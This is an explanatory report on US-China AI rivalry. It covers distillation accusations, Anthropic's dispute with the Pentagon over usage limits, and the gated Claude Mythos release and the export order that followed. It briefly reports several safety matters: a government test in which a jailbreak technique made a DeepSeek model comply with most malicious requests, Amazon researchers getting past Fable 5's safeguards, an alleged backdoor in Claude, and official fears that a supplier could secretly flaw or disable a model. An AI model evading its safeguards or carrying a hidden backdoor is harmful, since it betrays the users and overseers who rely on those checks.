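China's commerce ministry called the September accusation groundless. Its spokesperson said that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and promised countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. Chen and Li added that the American agencies had published no evidence. In July the ministry had also accused American companies of training on Chinese models.

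That accusation has some support. People's Daily's *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Meta used Alibaba's Qwen, among other models, to train a system code-named Avocado. But the comparison is imperfect, because Alibaba publishes many Qwen models under licences that allow such use, while Anthropic's terms forbid it.

The companies have said less. Alibaba did not respond when the Global Times asked about the June accusation. DeepSeek's researchers told reviewers for the journal *Nature* in 2025 that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, though the web pages it was trained on contained AI-generated text. They said this before Anthropic published its figures. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is an exception among the large Chinese developers. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly banned distillation of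 competitors' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). Anthropic has not accused ByteDance.

Both sides agree that distillation can be legitimate but disagree about whether a developer may forbid it. Using stolen payment cards is fraud in any case, but Anthropic has asked Congress to clarify that "distillation attacks" are illegal, which suggests that current law does not clearly cover the copying itself. American developers have also trained on other people's work without permission. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over its use of pirated books.

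### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

In May 2026, the month Trump visited Beijing, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) set out the company's reasons for wanting a longer American lead in AI. It argued that computing power matters most in building advanced AI and that the United States and its allies have far more of it than China. It said Chinese developers still stay within months of the leaders by smuggling American chips or renting them in foreign data centres, and by distilling American models, which means training their own models on the outputs of American ones.

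In Anthropic's first scenario, Washington closes both routes and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. Democracies then have time to strengthen their defences before China has equivalent models, and they set the rules for AI. In the second, Washington does little and China catches up, which gives the Communist Party better tools for repression and hacking. Anthropic also expects that a close race would make companies and governments on both sides less careful. It cited a US government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

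Anthropic asked for stricter chip controls, penalties for distillation and government help in selling American AI abroad. All three would help Anthropic commercially. People's Daily reported that DeepSeek charged $3.96 per million output tokens (the word fragments that models process) for V4 Pro, while Anthropic charged $20 for Claude Opus 5.5. Restrictions that slow DeepSeek or discourage its customers would relieve pressure on Anthropic's prices. But Anthropic gave up revenue to enforce its ownership rule, and its fear of Chinese state power would be reasonable even if Anthropic did not profit from it. The conflict of interest is a good reason to check its factual claims closely.

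The claim that distillation explains much of China's progress most needs checking. Anthropic's counts of exchanges do not show how much any Chinese model improved. Lambert considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. He estimated that Moonshot's and MiniMax's came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model meaningfully, but he doubted that distillation was crucial to these companies' progress. He wrote in February, before the larger figures were published. At the length he assumed for each exchange, Alibaba's 151 million would amount to roughly 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. A substantial benefit is therefore more plausible for Alibaba, but some of the traffic was ordinary programming help, and outsiders cannot check Anthropic's logs.

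The next Chinese models may soon provide better evidence of how much distillation matters. Anthropic said in October that its new safeguards left distillers with 90 to 99% less data to collect, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). If distillation was essential, these models should fall further behind unless their developers find another source, so keeping pace without one would mean that Anthropic overestimated its importance.

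Another objection is that exclusion speeds up the development of Chinese substitutes. Anthropic replied that Beijing was subsidising its chip industry long before the American controls, and cited an estimate that Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. This reply is good on chips but weaker on models, since Chinese companies had alternatives ready within days of OpenAI's 2024 announcement, and every customer who switched gave them revenue and experience. But OpenAI's block was probably not the main cause of these substitutes' development, because Beijing's own ban on ChatGPT already protected Chinese companies from much of the competition.

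### China's restrictions on Claude

Beijing also has security objections. For example, its vulnerability database reported an alleged backdoor in Claude, which led Alibaba to ban the model internally. Anthropic's rules already made Claude unavailable in China, so the ban could only affect people who were breaking them. This fits Anthropic's allegation that Alibaba staff used Claude widely, including for their own AI research.

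Chinese officials have an obvious reason to worry about a backdoor, or hidden way into a system, in a program that reads a company's source code. They also had a political reason to publicise the claim while Washington was calling Chinese models a security risk. Xiao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, reported the finding without endorsing it. She described a pattern of reciprocal measures by the two governments that could undermine their planned talks on AI.

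### Chinese models in American companies

While American companies were restricting access, Chinese developers were giving many of their models away. Amazon now offers Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to its cloud customers, and Microsoft offers DeepSeek's R1. Chen and Li reported that by early September, Chinese models had handled more text than American ones for 19 consecutive weeks on OpenRouter, an American marketplace where programmers can choose among models. OpenRouter does not count customers who buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so its figures are better evidence of popularity with cost-conscious programmers than of overall market share. Anthropic argues that large businesses still mostly prefer closed models. Nearly 200 American startups have urged Washington not to cut off Chinese open-weight models, arguing that losing them would make American companies less competitive.

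A Department of Homeland Security order, dated 24 July 2026 and published on 20 October, requires federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). The order, issued under a 2018 law on the security of government supply chains, also covers other companies' products developed using DeepSeek's technology. It excludes national security systems, and agencies can request exceptions. Private companies can still use DeepSeek, but a software supplier with both government and commercial customers might drop it from all its products to avoid keeping two versions.

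Open-weight models give China a different kind of influence from Anthropic's because their developers cannot switch them off. A government in Africa or Southeast Asia that saw Washington cut off foreign users of Fable 5 in June therefore has a good reason to choose a Chinese model. China gains customers for its paid services and programmers who know its tools. Its models may also spread Chinese censorship to other countries, although users can retrain them.

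Beijing may not always allow this openness. The commerce ministry has reportedly discussed limiting foreign access to Chinese models, which it could do through export licences. In 2020 China began requiring these licences for recommendation algorithms, which gave it a say over any sale of TikTok. Similar limits on AI models could not recall published weights, but they could stop the release of new models abroad, including to the American startups that lobbied Washington to preserve their access. According to Anthropic, some Chinese developers are already keeping their best models private.

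## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's rules against Chinese customers suited the US government, but the Pentagon objected to its rules for the American military. In March 2026 the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk" under two laws that Congress passed to keep spies and saboteurs out of government computer systems. A federal court in California has since ruled against the Pentagon on one of these laws, and an appeals court in Washington has ruled in its favor on the other.

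### The two exceptions

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 they gained access to Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other contractors' platforms. That July the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million and made agreements of the same size with OpenAI, Google and xAI.

The fullest account of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin drew on both sides' emails and sworn statements. In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its AI platform for staff. It told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal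 autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the exceptions in emails to Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official. He argued that AI had enabled forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also said that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that a mistake could kill people. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

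On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract. He met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. But he said that no supplier would ever hold a veto over the Pentagon, and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied both that Claude was too dangerous to use and that the Pentagon could not do without it.

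Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on it six months to do so. Hegseth then announced the supply chain designation on X and barred anyone who did business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. He signed the formal paperwork on 3 March. The next day Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, but they did not reach one.

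### Contract, usage policy and model

The contract, the usage policy and the model itself could each restrict the Pentagon, and the public argument often ran them together.

The Pentagon wanted its "all lawful uses" clause in the contract, so that no rule of Anthropic's could go further than the law.

The two exceptions were in the usage policy. The companies that supplied Claude to the Pentagon had accepted a looser version than the public one. By January 2026 it permitted offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection.

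The model could also refuse a request. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that commercial Claude refused some of the agency's requests, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. Claude Gov had no filter that could block requests. It had a monitor that scored their risk, but Anthropic could not see the scores.

The dispute was over whether the contract would require the Pentagon to follow Anthropic's usage policy. Anthropic was asking for a promise that it had no technical means of enforcing. It could not see what the Pentagon typed, and could not change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. SpaceX, by contrast, could directly limit how Ukraine used its technology, for example by slowing a drone in flight.

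This undermined the Pentagon's first justification. In a four-page memo of 2 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". The government later dropped that claim and argued that Anthropic might hide a flaw in a future version. Testing could miss a deliberately hidden flaw, but that risk applies to every AI supplier, and the Pentagon decides when to install a new version. Government lawyers therefore turned to whether Anthropic could be trusted. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that one of them, Sharon Swingle, cited a "very real prospect of new red lines" at a hearing in May.

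### What the label does to contractors

Suppose a software company uses Claude in one maintenance program for the US Air Force and another for airlines. Hegseth's post on X would have required it to stop using Claude altogether or give up its military work. The formal designation is narrower, so the company has to remove Claude from the Air Force program but can keep it in the airline program. Government lawyers conceded in court that no law authorised the broader ban, though Hegseth had not withdrawn it when Lin ruled in August.

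In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its departments 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and told them to write the prohibition into current and future contracts. Before the scope of the ban was clear, more than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic with worries about working with it, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a non-military contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026 revenue. The company had an obvious interest in a high figure, and an injunction suspended most of the measures before anyone could test the estimate.

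Congress created this power with other targets in mind. The older law, from 2010, concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the threat as coming from foreign intelligence, terrorists or "other hostile elements". The law lets the defence secretary skip the procedures that normally protect a contractor from exclusion. Lin thought this made sense for foreign agents, who generally lack a constitutional right to a hearing, but much less for a company in San Francisco.

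Congress passed the newer law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, after alarm in Washington about the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky and Chinese telecoms equipment. Homeland Security also used it against DeepSeek in July 2026. Unlike the older law, it defines risk to cover acts by "any person" and doesn't mention an adversary, which helped the Pentagon in court.

### Two lawsuits

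Anthropic sued twice on 9 March because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. Hickey (2026) explained in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* that the 2018 act lets an excluded company go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days. Anthropic challenged everything else, including Trump's order, before Lin in San Francisco.

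Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 act. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtained AI during the war with Iran. Anthropic could therefore work for civilian agencies, but MeriTalk noted that defence contractors still could not use its models on Pentagon work. The Pentagon later refused Anthropic's request to reconsider, MLex reported.

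On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for protected speech and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. Michael's memo was important evidence because he had written that the risk grew when Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also took his email about being "very close" to a deal, sent the day after the designation, as a sign that the security rationale was a pretext. She rejected a separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. According to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), her final order permanently blocked the measures but left the Pentagon free to drop Claude.

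Less than a month later, on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design so that it would not perform national security functions (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Anthropic had argued that the 2018 act required bad intent. The majority disagreed, interpreting "manipulate" as skilfully arranging or controlling something and "deny" as declining to allow it, so Anthropic's reasons for its actions did not matter (CCIA, *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026).

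Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the act as aimed at deception by "nefarious actors", and objected that the majority's definition makes a contractor a risk simply for being willing and able to enforce limits that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, warned that the ruling would make companies wary of defence work. CCIA has an interest in the outcome, but its warning follows from the ruling, because software licences often restrict how customers may use a product.

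The two rulings are compatible as interpretations of two statutes, one of which requires an adversary, but their factual findings are much harder to reconcile. Lin found no articulable basis for suspecting sabotage, whereas the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Much of the gap arose because the appeals judges thought national security assessments called for deference, while Lin thought the government's own conduct had contradicted its assessment.

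On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. The government's appeal against Lin's March injunction had been waiting for the D.C. Circuit's ruling.

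The two sides kept talking, but they had reached no settlement by late November. Amodei met senior White House officials on 17 April to discuss Mythos, and the press reported that the National Security Agency had begun using it. Meanwhile, the Pentagon was finishing its replacement of Claude. In September, its chief technology officer said it had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). Even if the full court clears Anthropic's name, the Pentagon may not return as a customer.

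### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

xAI agreed to "all lawful" use on classified systems a few days before Anthropic's deadline. No published exceptions accompanied that agreement.

OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of Trump's order. It said its three red lines ruled out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. But the contract allowed use for "all lawful purposes", and its weapons clause applied only where law or Pentagon policy already required human control. OpenAI argued that the contract locked in those laws and policies as they stood at signing, so later changes would not loosen the limits.

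Critics replied that much surveillance of Americans is already lawful because agencies can buy personal data from commercial brokers without a warrant. Within days OpenAI and the Pentagon added wording to their contract that ruled out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through purchased data. They also agreed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA could not use the service without another contract change. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the rushed announcement had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

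Google followed in April with a classified agreement covering "any lawful government purpose", The Information reported. Under the reported text, the system was not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Google also had no right to veto lawful operational decisions and had to help adjust its safety filters at the government's request. "Not intended for" is weaker than a prohibition, and safety filters offer little protection against a customer that can have them changed.

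OpenAI could in principle block a Pentagon request, which Anthropic never could, because OpenAI runs its models for the Pentagon in the cloud, with its own safety filters and with security-cleared staff involved. If the Pentagon's main fear had been losing a model in the middle of an operation, OpenAI's arrangement should have worried it more than Anthropic's. The likelier obstacle was Anthropic's insistence on a written limit beyond the law, which it defended in public. OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's principle that the law sets the limits and then negotiated over which laws to write down.

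The difference in outcome still seems out of proportion to the difference in terms, and OpenAI itself told the government that it opposed the designation. In a leaked internal message, Amodei called OpenAI's safety measures "safety theater" and suggested that the administration disliked Anthropic partly for not supporting Trump. He later apologised for the tone.

Anthropic's rivals gained the classified work. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with several companies, including OpenAI, Google, SpaceX, Microsoft and Amazon, to put AI on its classified networks. Anthropic gained some public goodwill, and Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store the weekend after Trump's order.

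### Claude in American operations

The D.C. Circuit's April order, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), confirms that the Pentagon had used Claude in connection with "various military operations" since 2024. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that American forces used Claude, through the data company Palantir, in the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. It also reported that US Central Command used Claude in the strikes on Iran that began on 28 February, the day after Trump's order. According to the *Washington Post*, a Pentagon targeting system that included Claude suggested hundreds of Iranian targets and ranked them by importance. These press accounts rely on unnamed sources and do not show how much any strike depended on Claude's output.

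One operation contributed to the dispute. Michael said that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in it in a conversation with a contractor. He did not identify any attempt to stop that use, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to Claude's use in the operation. Anthropic's policy did not forbid the use of Claude that the press described in Iran, provided that people made the final decisions. But a system that proposes hundreds of targets a day can leave an officer little time to examine each one, and Anthropic's exception does not specify how much examination is enough.

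### What the exceptions leave open

The surveillance exception protects only Americans. Anthropic said it supported lawful foreign intelligence work, which its military usage policy allowed. An agency could therefore use Claude to sift the phone calls of millions of Canadians or Pakistanis without breaking the rule. Microsoft, by contrast, cut off an Israeli unit under terms that protect civilians everywhere. The distinction has a legal basis, since the American constitution gives foreigners abroad little protection from American spies. But Amodei's argument that AI makes mass surveillance newly powerful applies equally to spying on foreigners.

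The weapons exception is also narrower than it sounds. Amodei wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, and he offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable. If a future Claude passes the necessary tests, his stated objection would no longer apply. People who object on moral grounds to machines deciding to kill therefore cannot count on Anthropic as a permanent ally. The exception also never covered weapons that rely on other software, which the Pentagon can build or buy without a language model.

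### Who should set the limits?

Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people would decide what the armed forces do, "not unelected tech executives". The argument behind the insult is serious. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can forbid a weapon or refuse to pay for it, but no citizen can vote out Amodei for setting the wrong limits. A military also has to plan around its tools, and if every supplier attached its own moral conditions, officers would need to know the views of each company whose code was in their systems. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, made a moderate version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He accepted that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objected to a supplier of essential technology keeping control over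 lawful military uses.

The best factual support for this view is Michael's account of a meeting on 4 December 2025. He said Anthropic's leaders stated that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of their red lines. A general would then need a company's permission during an attack, and so would not have full command. Anthropic denied a similar account in the *Washington Post* and said it had agreed to missile defence. Against this view, the restrictions had been in place for two years without a documented complaint that they had obstructed an operation, and the government awarded Anthropic a top-secret clearance during that time.

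The Pentagon also depended on Claude. It was reportedly the only leading AI model on the Pentagon's classified networks when the dispute began, so Hegseth exaggerated when he said he had many other suppliers. But Anthropic could only delay the military, not veto its decisions for long, because the Pentagon replaced Claude in most classified work in little more than six months. Ukraine has not managed to do the same with Starlink in four years.

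The Pentagon's position depends heavily on the word "lawful", and elected officials do not always settle its meaning in public. From 2006 the NSA collected the phone records of most Americans in bulk under secret court orders. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the underlying statute had never authorised the programme. During those years, the government's lawyers would have read a contract permitting "all lawful uses" as covering the collection. On autonomous weapons, the main American limit is a Pentagon directive calling for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the Pentagon can rewrite.

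This history makes a persuasive case that surveillance law lags behind the technology. OpenAI's amendment supports it too, since the Pentagon agreed within days to a restriction on purchased data that the law did not require. The lag is a weaker argument for letting companies set the limits themselves. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions during a commercial negotiation and could drop the last two in another. Congress could write a more durable rule that binds every supplier.

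Anthropic's right to refuse the clause is the easiest part of its case. Both sides agreed in Lin's court that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, and Amodei had offered to help it switch. The government's lawyers answered that ending a contract would not remove Claude from products for which Anthropic was only a subcontractor. That is a real problem, but Lin noted that Michael had not mentioned it in his memo and that ordinary procurement rules seemed able to handle it. The subcontracting problem also could not have justified telling the Treasury to stop using Claude, or telling an arms manufacturer to avoid Anthropic in its civilian business.

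Evidence that the punishment chilled speech is mixed. Thirty-eight employees of leading AI companies told Lin that it would discourage professional debate about AI's risks. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists retired military officers, 149 former judges and Catholic theologians among those who filed briefs for Anthropic in Washington, so the designation did not silence everyone. It may have had more effect on smaller contractors, who cannot afford two lawsuits. The designation does not explain why Anthropic's rivals accepted the clause, because xAI signed before it and OpenAI was already negotiating.

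In June, the White House addressed the fear of a sudden cut-off more directly with a presidential memo that barred suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on unless they have prior approval. The rule applies to every company and does not require calling any of them an adversary. It also makes OpenAI's control over its own filters less certain, since tightening a filter could count as degrading the model.

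### Reactions abroad

The designation affects foreign companies that sell to the Pentagon, because the ban on Claude applies to defence contracts wherever the contractor is based. It does not stop allied governments from using Claude themselves. British officials saw the dispute as an opportunity, and in April the *Financial Times* reported that they were preparing proposals to attract Anthropic, including a larger London office and a second stock market listing.

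European law would not have strengthened Anthropic's position. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so a European developer that refused a military use would have to rely on its contract, as Constantin pointed out. Mistral, the leading French developer, has instead been building models for defence.

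## Claude Mythos and the question of which countries get access

While Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court, European and Asian governments were asking it for access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had announced in April 2026 but decided not to sell openly. The model could find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software, so an organisation that got it early could repair its systems before attackers had a comparable tool. Anthropic's decisions about early access therefore affected which countries could prepare first. It made these decisions with growing American involvement until 12 June, when the Commerce Department barred all foreigners from the models that followed.

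### The value of a head start

A zero-day is a software flaw that the maker does not know about, so no repair exists. Whoever finds one can report it or use it to break in. Mythos Preview found thousands of zero-days. Techzine reported that one had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years and another in FreeBSD for 17. In Anthropic's tests, the model turned a flaw into a working attack on its own 72.4% of the time, while its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, almost never did. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other developers would have similar models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. Early access was most useful before then.

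Countries without access still benefited from some of the work, since Microsoft's repairs to Windows reach computers in Nairobi as well as Seattle. Early access mattered more for software that no American company would check, such as a national tax system or a regional bank's in-house programs. Some governments also wanted to judge for themselves how dangerous the model was. Mythos was useful for attack as well as defence. Anthropic engineers reportedly help the US National Security Agency use it in operations against foreign adversaries, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

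### Project Glasswing

Anthropic called the gated release Project Glasswing. *Project Glasswing* lists eleven launch partners besides Anthropic. They are the cloud and software companies Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the hardware makers Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and Nvidia, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. All eleven are based in the United States. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them.

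Partners had to use the model for defensive security work. Anthropic charged $125 per million output tokens, about six times what it later charged for Claude Opus 5.5, but set aside up to $100 million in credits for partners. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations, whose volunteers maintain code that large companies depend on. Later it let partners share their findings with outsiders, including regulators. A French regulator could then learn about a flaw in a French bank's software without access to Mythos, but only if a partner had found the flaw and chose to share it.

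On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, subject to its security requirements. The first group had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The new group included power, water, healthcare and communications companies, and many suppliers whose code other organisations use. Anthropic said it chose partners for which a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and estimated that a major attack on most partners could affect more than 100 million people.

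That criterion is a sensible way to protect as many people as possible, but it puts small countries at a disadvantage. Estonia has fewer than 1.4 million people, so an attack on its health records, however severe for Estonia, could never come close to the scale Anthropic described. Such a country has to rely on its foreign suppliers being on the list.

Anthropic's announcement did not name the new partners or their countries, so it is hard to say exactly which regions missed out. Its existing rules excluded China. Even if "more than 15" countries meant 20, over 170 members of the United Nations had no organisation in the new group. Anthropic said it intended to extend its geographical reach much further, and thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would eventually need tools of this kind.

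### Who asked and who decided

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was one of the first organisations outside the United States to stress-test Mythos, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. The institute could offer Anthropic skilled testers in return for access, and it later helped test the safeguards on Fable 5 before its release.

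The European Union had less to offer in exchange for access. The Next Web reported that euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several member states demanded access to Mythos after learning that it had found flaws in systems European banks and governments relied on. No European institution could see the findings. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026), Anthropic proposed in late May to admit ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and told the European Commission of its decision over the weekend of 30 May. ENISA would have been the first EU body in the programme, but the two sides had not yet agreed what it could do with the model.

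The US government wanted more access to Mythos for itself, which Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) described as the background to Dario Amodei's White House visit on 17 April. But later that month the White House told Anthropic that it opposed a plan to give Mythos access to about 70 more companies, which would have brought the total to roughly 120. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* attributed the objection to security concerns and a shortage of computing power. Anthropic replied that "Compute is not a constraint" and said it was discussing additional partners with the government (Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026)).

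Anthropic submitted its list although no law required it to. White House officials told the *Washington Post* that the administration had reviewed and approved 111 organisations, and that Anthropic then disclosed about 50 more and took several days to identify them. They said one of these was a South Korean telecommunications company with suspected ties to China (Kim (2026), in *South Korean Telecom Firm Suspected of Ties to China*). A person familiar with the matter said Anthropic promptly revoked the company's access. South Korea's three main operators, KT, LG Uplus and SK Telecom, denied involvement (The Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban*).

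The officials who gave this account were defending a drastic order, and their totals do not match Anthropic's published figures of about 50 original partners and 150 new ones. But Anthropic itself has said that it worked closely with the government before the expansion. It seems clear that by May, American officials were reviewing at least part of the list of partners.

### 9 to 12 June: release and shutdown

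On Tuesday 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5, with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, went on sale to the public. Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners.

The government then learned that researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from accessing either model. The ban included Anthropic's foreign employees. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that night and called the order a misunderstanding.

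The order relied on the concept of a deemed export. American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. If a chip designer in Texas shows controlled blueprints to an Indian colleague, their company has exported the blueprints to India and may need a licence. The ordinary rule exempts permanent residents, but Anthropic mentioned no exemption when it described the June order.

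A laboratory can apply this rule because it knows who its employees are, but an AI company with hundreds of millions of users cannot do the same with its customers. The location checks that Anthropic uses to exclude China reveal little about citizenship. A location check limited to the United States would block an American student in Paris, whom the order allowed to use Fable 5, and admit a French student in Boston, whom the order barred.

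Business customers made the problem worse. If a Chicago insurance company had built Fable 5 into its claims software, Anthropic would see requests from the company's account without knowing which employee had sent them, and a request from one Brazilian claims handler would break the rule. The order took effect immediately, so Anthropic had no time to check users' nationalities. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised affected companies to find every tool that might pass a request to the banned models. The firm knew of no earlier case in which the United States had used export controls against a particular frontier model.

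The order named Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and some early testers kept access to the older Mythos Preview after the shutdown. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, identified two of them, Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos, both American. ENISA lost the access that Anthropic had offered it less than two weeks earlier.

### Was the safeguard bypass the real reason?

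A ban on foreigners is an odd response to a weakness in a model's safeguards, since an American criminal could exploit it just as well. Two explanations are plausible, and both may be true.

One possible explanation for the nationality rule is that the Commerce Department used the power it had. No American law lets an agency recall an AI model because its safeguards are weak, but the department can restrict exports without going to court first. The other is that officials were mainly worried about who was using Mythos. The *Post* reported that they had been considering export controls for weeks, since the dispute over the Korean company, and Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) also reported American concern about partners with links to China. A nationality rule makes much more sense as a response to that concern than to weak safeguards.

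Anthropic's tests weaken the safety case for the order. After reviewing the evidence with the US government and Amazon, the company reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models could find the same flaws. One was Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI that the US government could not switch off. Anthropic clearly stood to benefit from this finding, but anyone with access to the other models could check it.

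Critics of Anthropic thought it had brought the order on itself. Peter Girnus, a security researcher, said that a company could not "describe your product as a munition in every press release" and expect governments to ignore it (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Dean Ball, who had briefly worked in the Trump administration, called the order "simply cartoonish". He could not tell whether the administration was targeting Anthropic, which the Pentagon had declared a supply chain risk in March, or being extremely cautious about security. He also pointed out that the administration wanted to sell advanced AI chips to China while keeping American models from Britain.

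### What the allies wanted

The G7 summit in Évian began three days after the order. Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access to cutting-edge US AI models* reports that leaders raised access to American models with Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, at the opening dinner on 15 June. They discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners", either countries or companies, access to advanced models. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, told Fortune (2026) that the other six G7 members were "quite annoyed and upset", and that the order was "inaugurating an era" in which Washington would use AI as a weapon against its allies.

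Europeans made a gentler argument in public. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said that allies' financial systems were interconnected and that Europeans' safe use of the best models was in the mutual interest (The National (2026)). This is a good argument about banks, because an attack on a German clearing house could cause losses in New York. Emmanuel Macron said he expected progress on wider access within weeks (Stargardter (2026), *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). He was right about foreign users of Fable 5, but European institutions that wanted Mythos had to wait longer.

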